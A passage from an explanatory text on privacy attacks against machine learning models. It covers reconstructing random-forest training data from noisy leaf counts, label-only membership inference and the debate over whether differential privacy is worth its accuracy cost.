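Adding noise to a random forest's leaf counts makes its training data harder to reconstruct, but doesn't always prevent reconstruction. Ferry and colleagues used a solver to find records that fit an ordinary forest's leaf counts, and Gorgé and colleagues later extended the attack to noisy counts. The attacker knows how the forest adds noise, so the solver can look for the dataset most likely to have produced the noisy counts.

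They trained forests on 100 records at a time. After matching each reconstructed record to a real one, they calculated the share of yes-or-no features that were wrong. These are the results for the criminal-defendant dataset COMPAS, using trees with up to five levels:

| Epsilon | 1 tree | 10 trees | 30 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 29% | 32% |
| 1 | 19% | 16% | 27% |
| 5 | 18% | 7% | 25% |
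| 10 | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 19% | 5% | 7% |

Random guessing gets 21% wrong. Ten trees leaked more than one tree did, as with ordinary forests. But with 30 trees, each tree's share of epsilon is so small that the extra noise can outweigh the extra information.

Gorgé and colleagues conclude that the only forests to resist the attack completely were no better than always predicting the most common outcome. They report some exceptions in their detailed results, mostly forests with 1 or 30 trees.

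These results are consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, which doesn't hide what is common in the population. The random guesses used for comparison don't account for how common each feature is, so it's unclear how much the attack revealed about particular people.

### Hiding scores and gradients

Withholding the model file prevents an attacker from reading a forest's leaf counts or an SVM's support vectors, and it blocks reconstruction attacks that need a network's weights. Hiding confidence scores blocks attacks that solve equations built from exact probabilities, as well as the usual form of LiRA, but attackers can still learn a lot from the predicted labels.

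In the earlier logistic regression with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, the record (1, 1) has a total of 1. Its distance from the boundary where the label changes is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The model's confidence rises with this distance, so an attacker who locates the boundary from the labels can estimate the hidden score.

Label-only membership attacks use the same idea. Preen and Smith describe attacks that alter a record and check whether its label changes, on the assumption that the labels of training records are harder to change. One such attack needs only one query. The assumption may not hold for an overgrown tree, where an unusual patient can be alone in a tiny leaf and a small change to his record moves him out of it. But the tree will still predict that patient's outcome correctly, which is a clue that his record was in the training data.

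Hiding gradients is even less effective against membership inference, since the best attacks rarely need them. Differential privacy's guarantee, by contrast, covers anything an attacker can compute from the finished model, including labels, scores and gradients.

### Is the protection worth its cost?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that the real-world risks are smaller than the research suggests. Differential privacy can reduce accuracy by ten points or more at settings that give meaningful privacy. He thinks defences that lose this much accuracy are often unnecessary, and that ordinary measures against overfitting can offer a better balance of privacy and accuracy.

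He argues in part that membership inference rarely gives a definite answer. Suppose Alice knows her neighbour Neil's age, job and postcode, and finds that a matching record was in the training data. That record could belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it's his. Even if Alice knew that Neil was in the data, she would learn his income only if everyone with those details earned about the same.

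Domingo-Ferrer also doubts reconstruction attacks, because an attacker without the original data can't tell which reconstructions are real. This objection is strong for many image attacks but weaker for ordinary forests, whose leaf counts sometimes leave only one possible dataset.

The main reply is that a few people can be very exposed even when the average risk is low. Neil can deny being in the data only if other people share his details, and a patient with a rare combination of diagnoses may share it with no one. Domingo-Ferrer says that outliers are easier to detect and that unusual combinations are more sensitive. He uses the first point to argue that tests with planted, unusual records are too pessimistic. Those tests may overstate the risk to a typical patient, but they are much more accurate for an unusual one.

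For this reason, Alrawajfeh and colleagues report the risk for individual records, citing a 2026 study of medical AI by Knolle and colleagues. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes that measuring attacks at low false-positive rates fits the European data-protection test of whether singling someone out is "reasonably likely".

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) says that detecting membership doesn't by itself show a privacy risk, especially if the training data contains no names or other identifiers. But it recommends checking which details an attacker needs, because the risk is serious if those details identify one person, as a unique diagnosis might.

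Protecting unusual patients can also make a model less useful to them. Clipping shrinks the largest gradients most, and these often come from unusual records, so the model learns less from those patients. Modi and colleagues tested a defence that goes further by dropping outlying records during private training. It cut the leakage that audits could detect, in some tests almost to zero, with little loss of overall accuracy. They found only a mild effect on minority groups when those groups were large enough or the defence removed few records.
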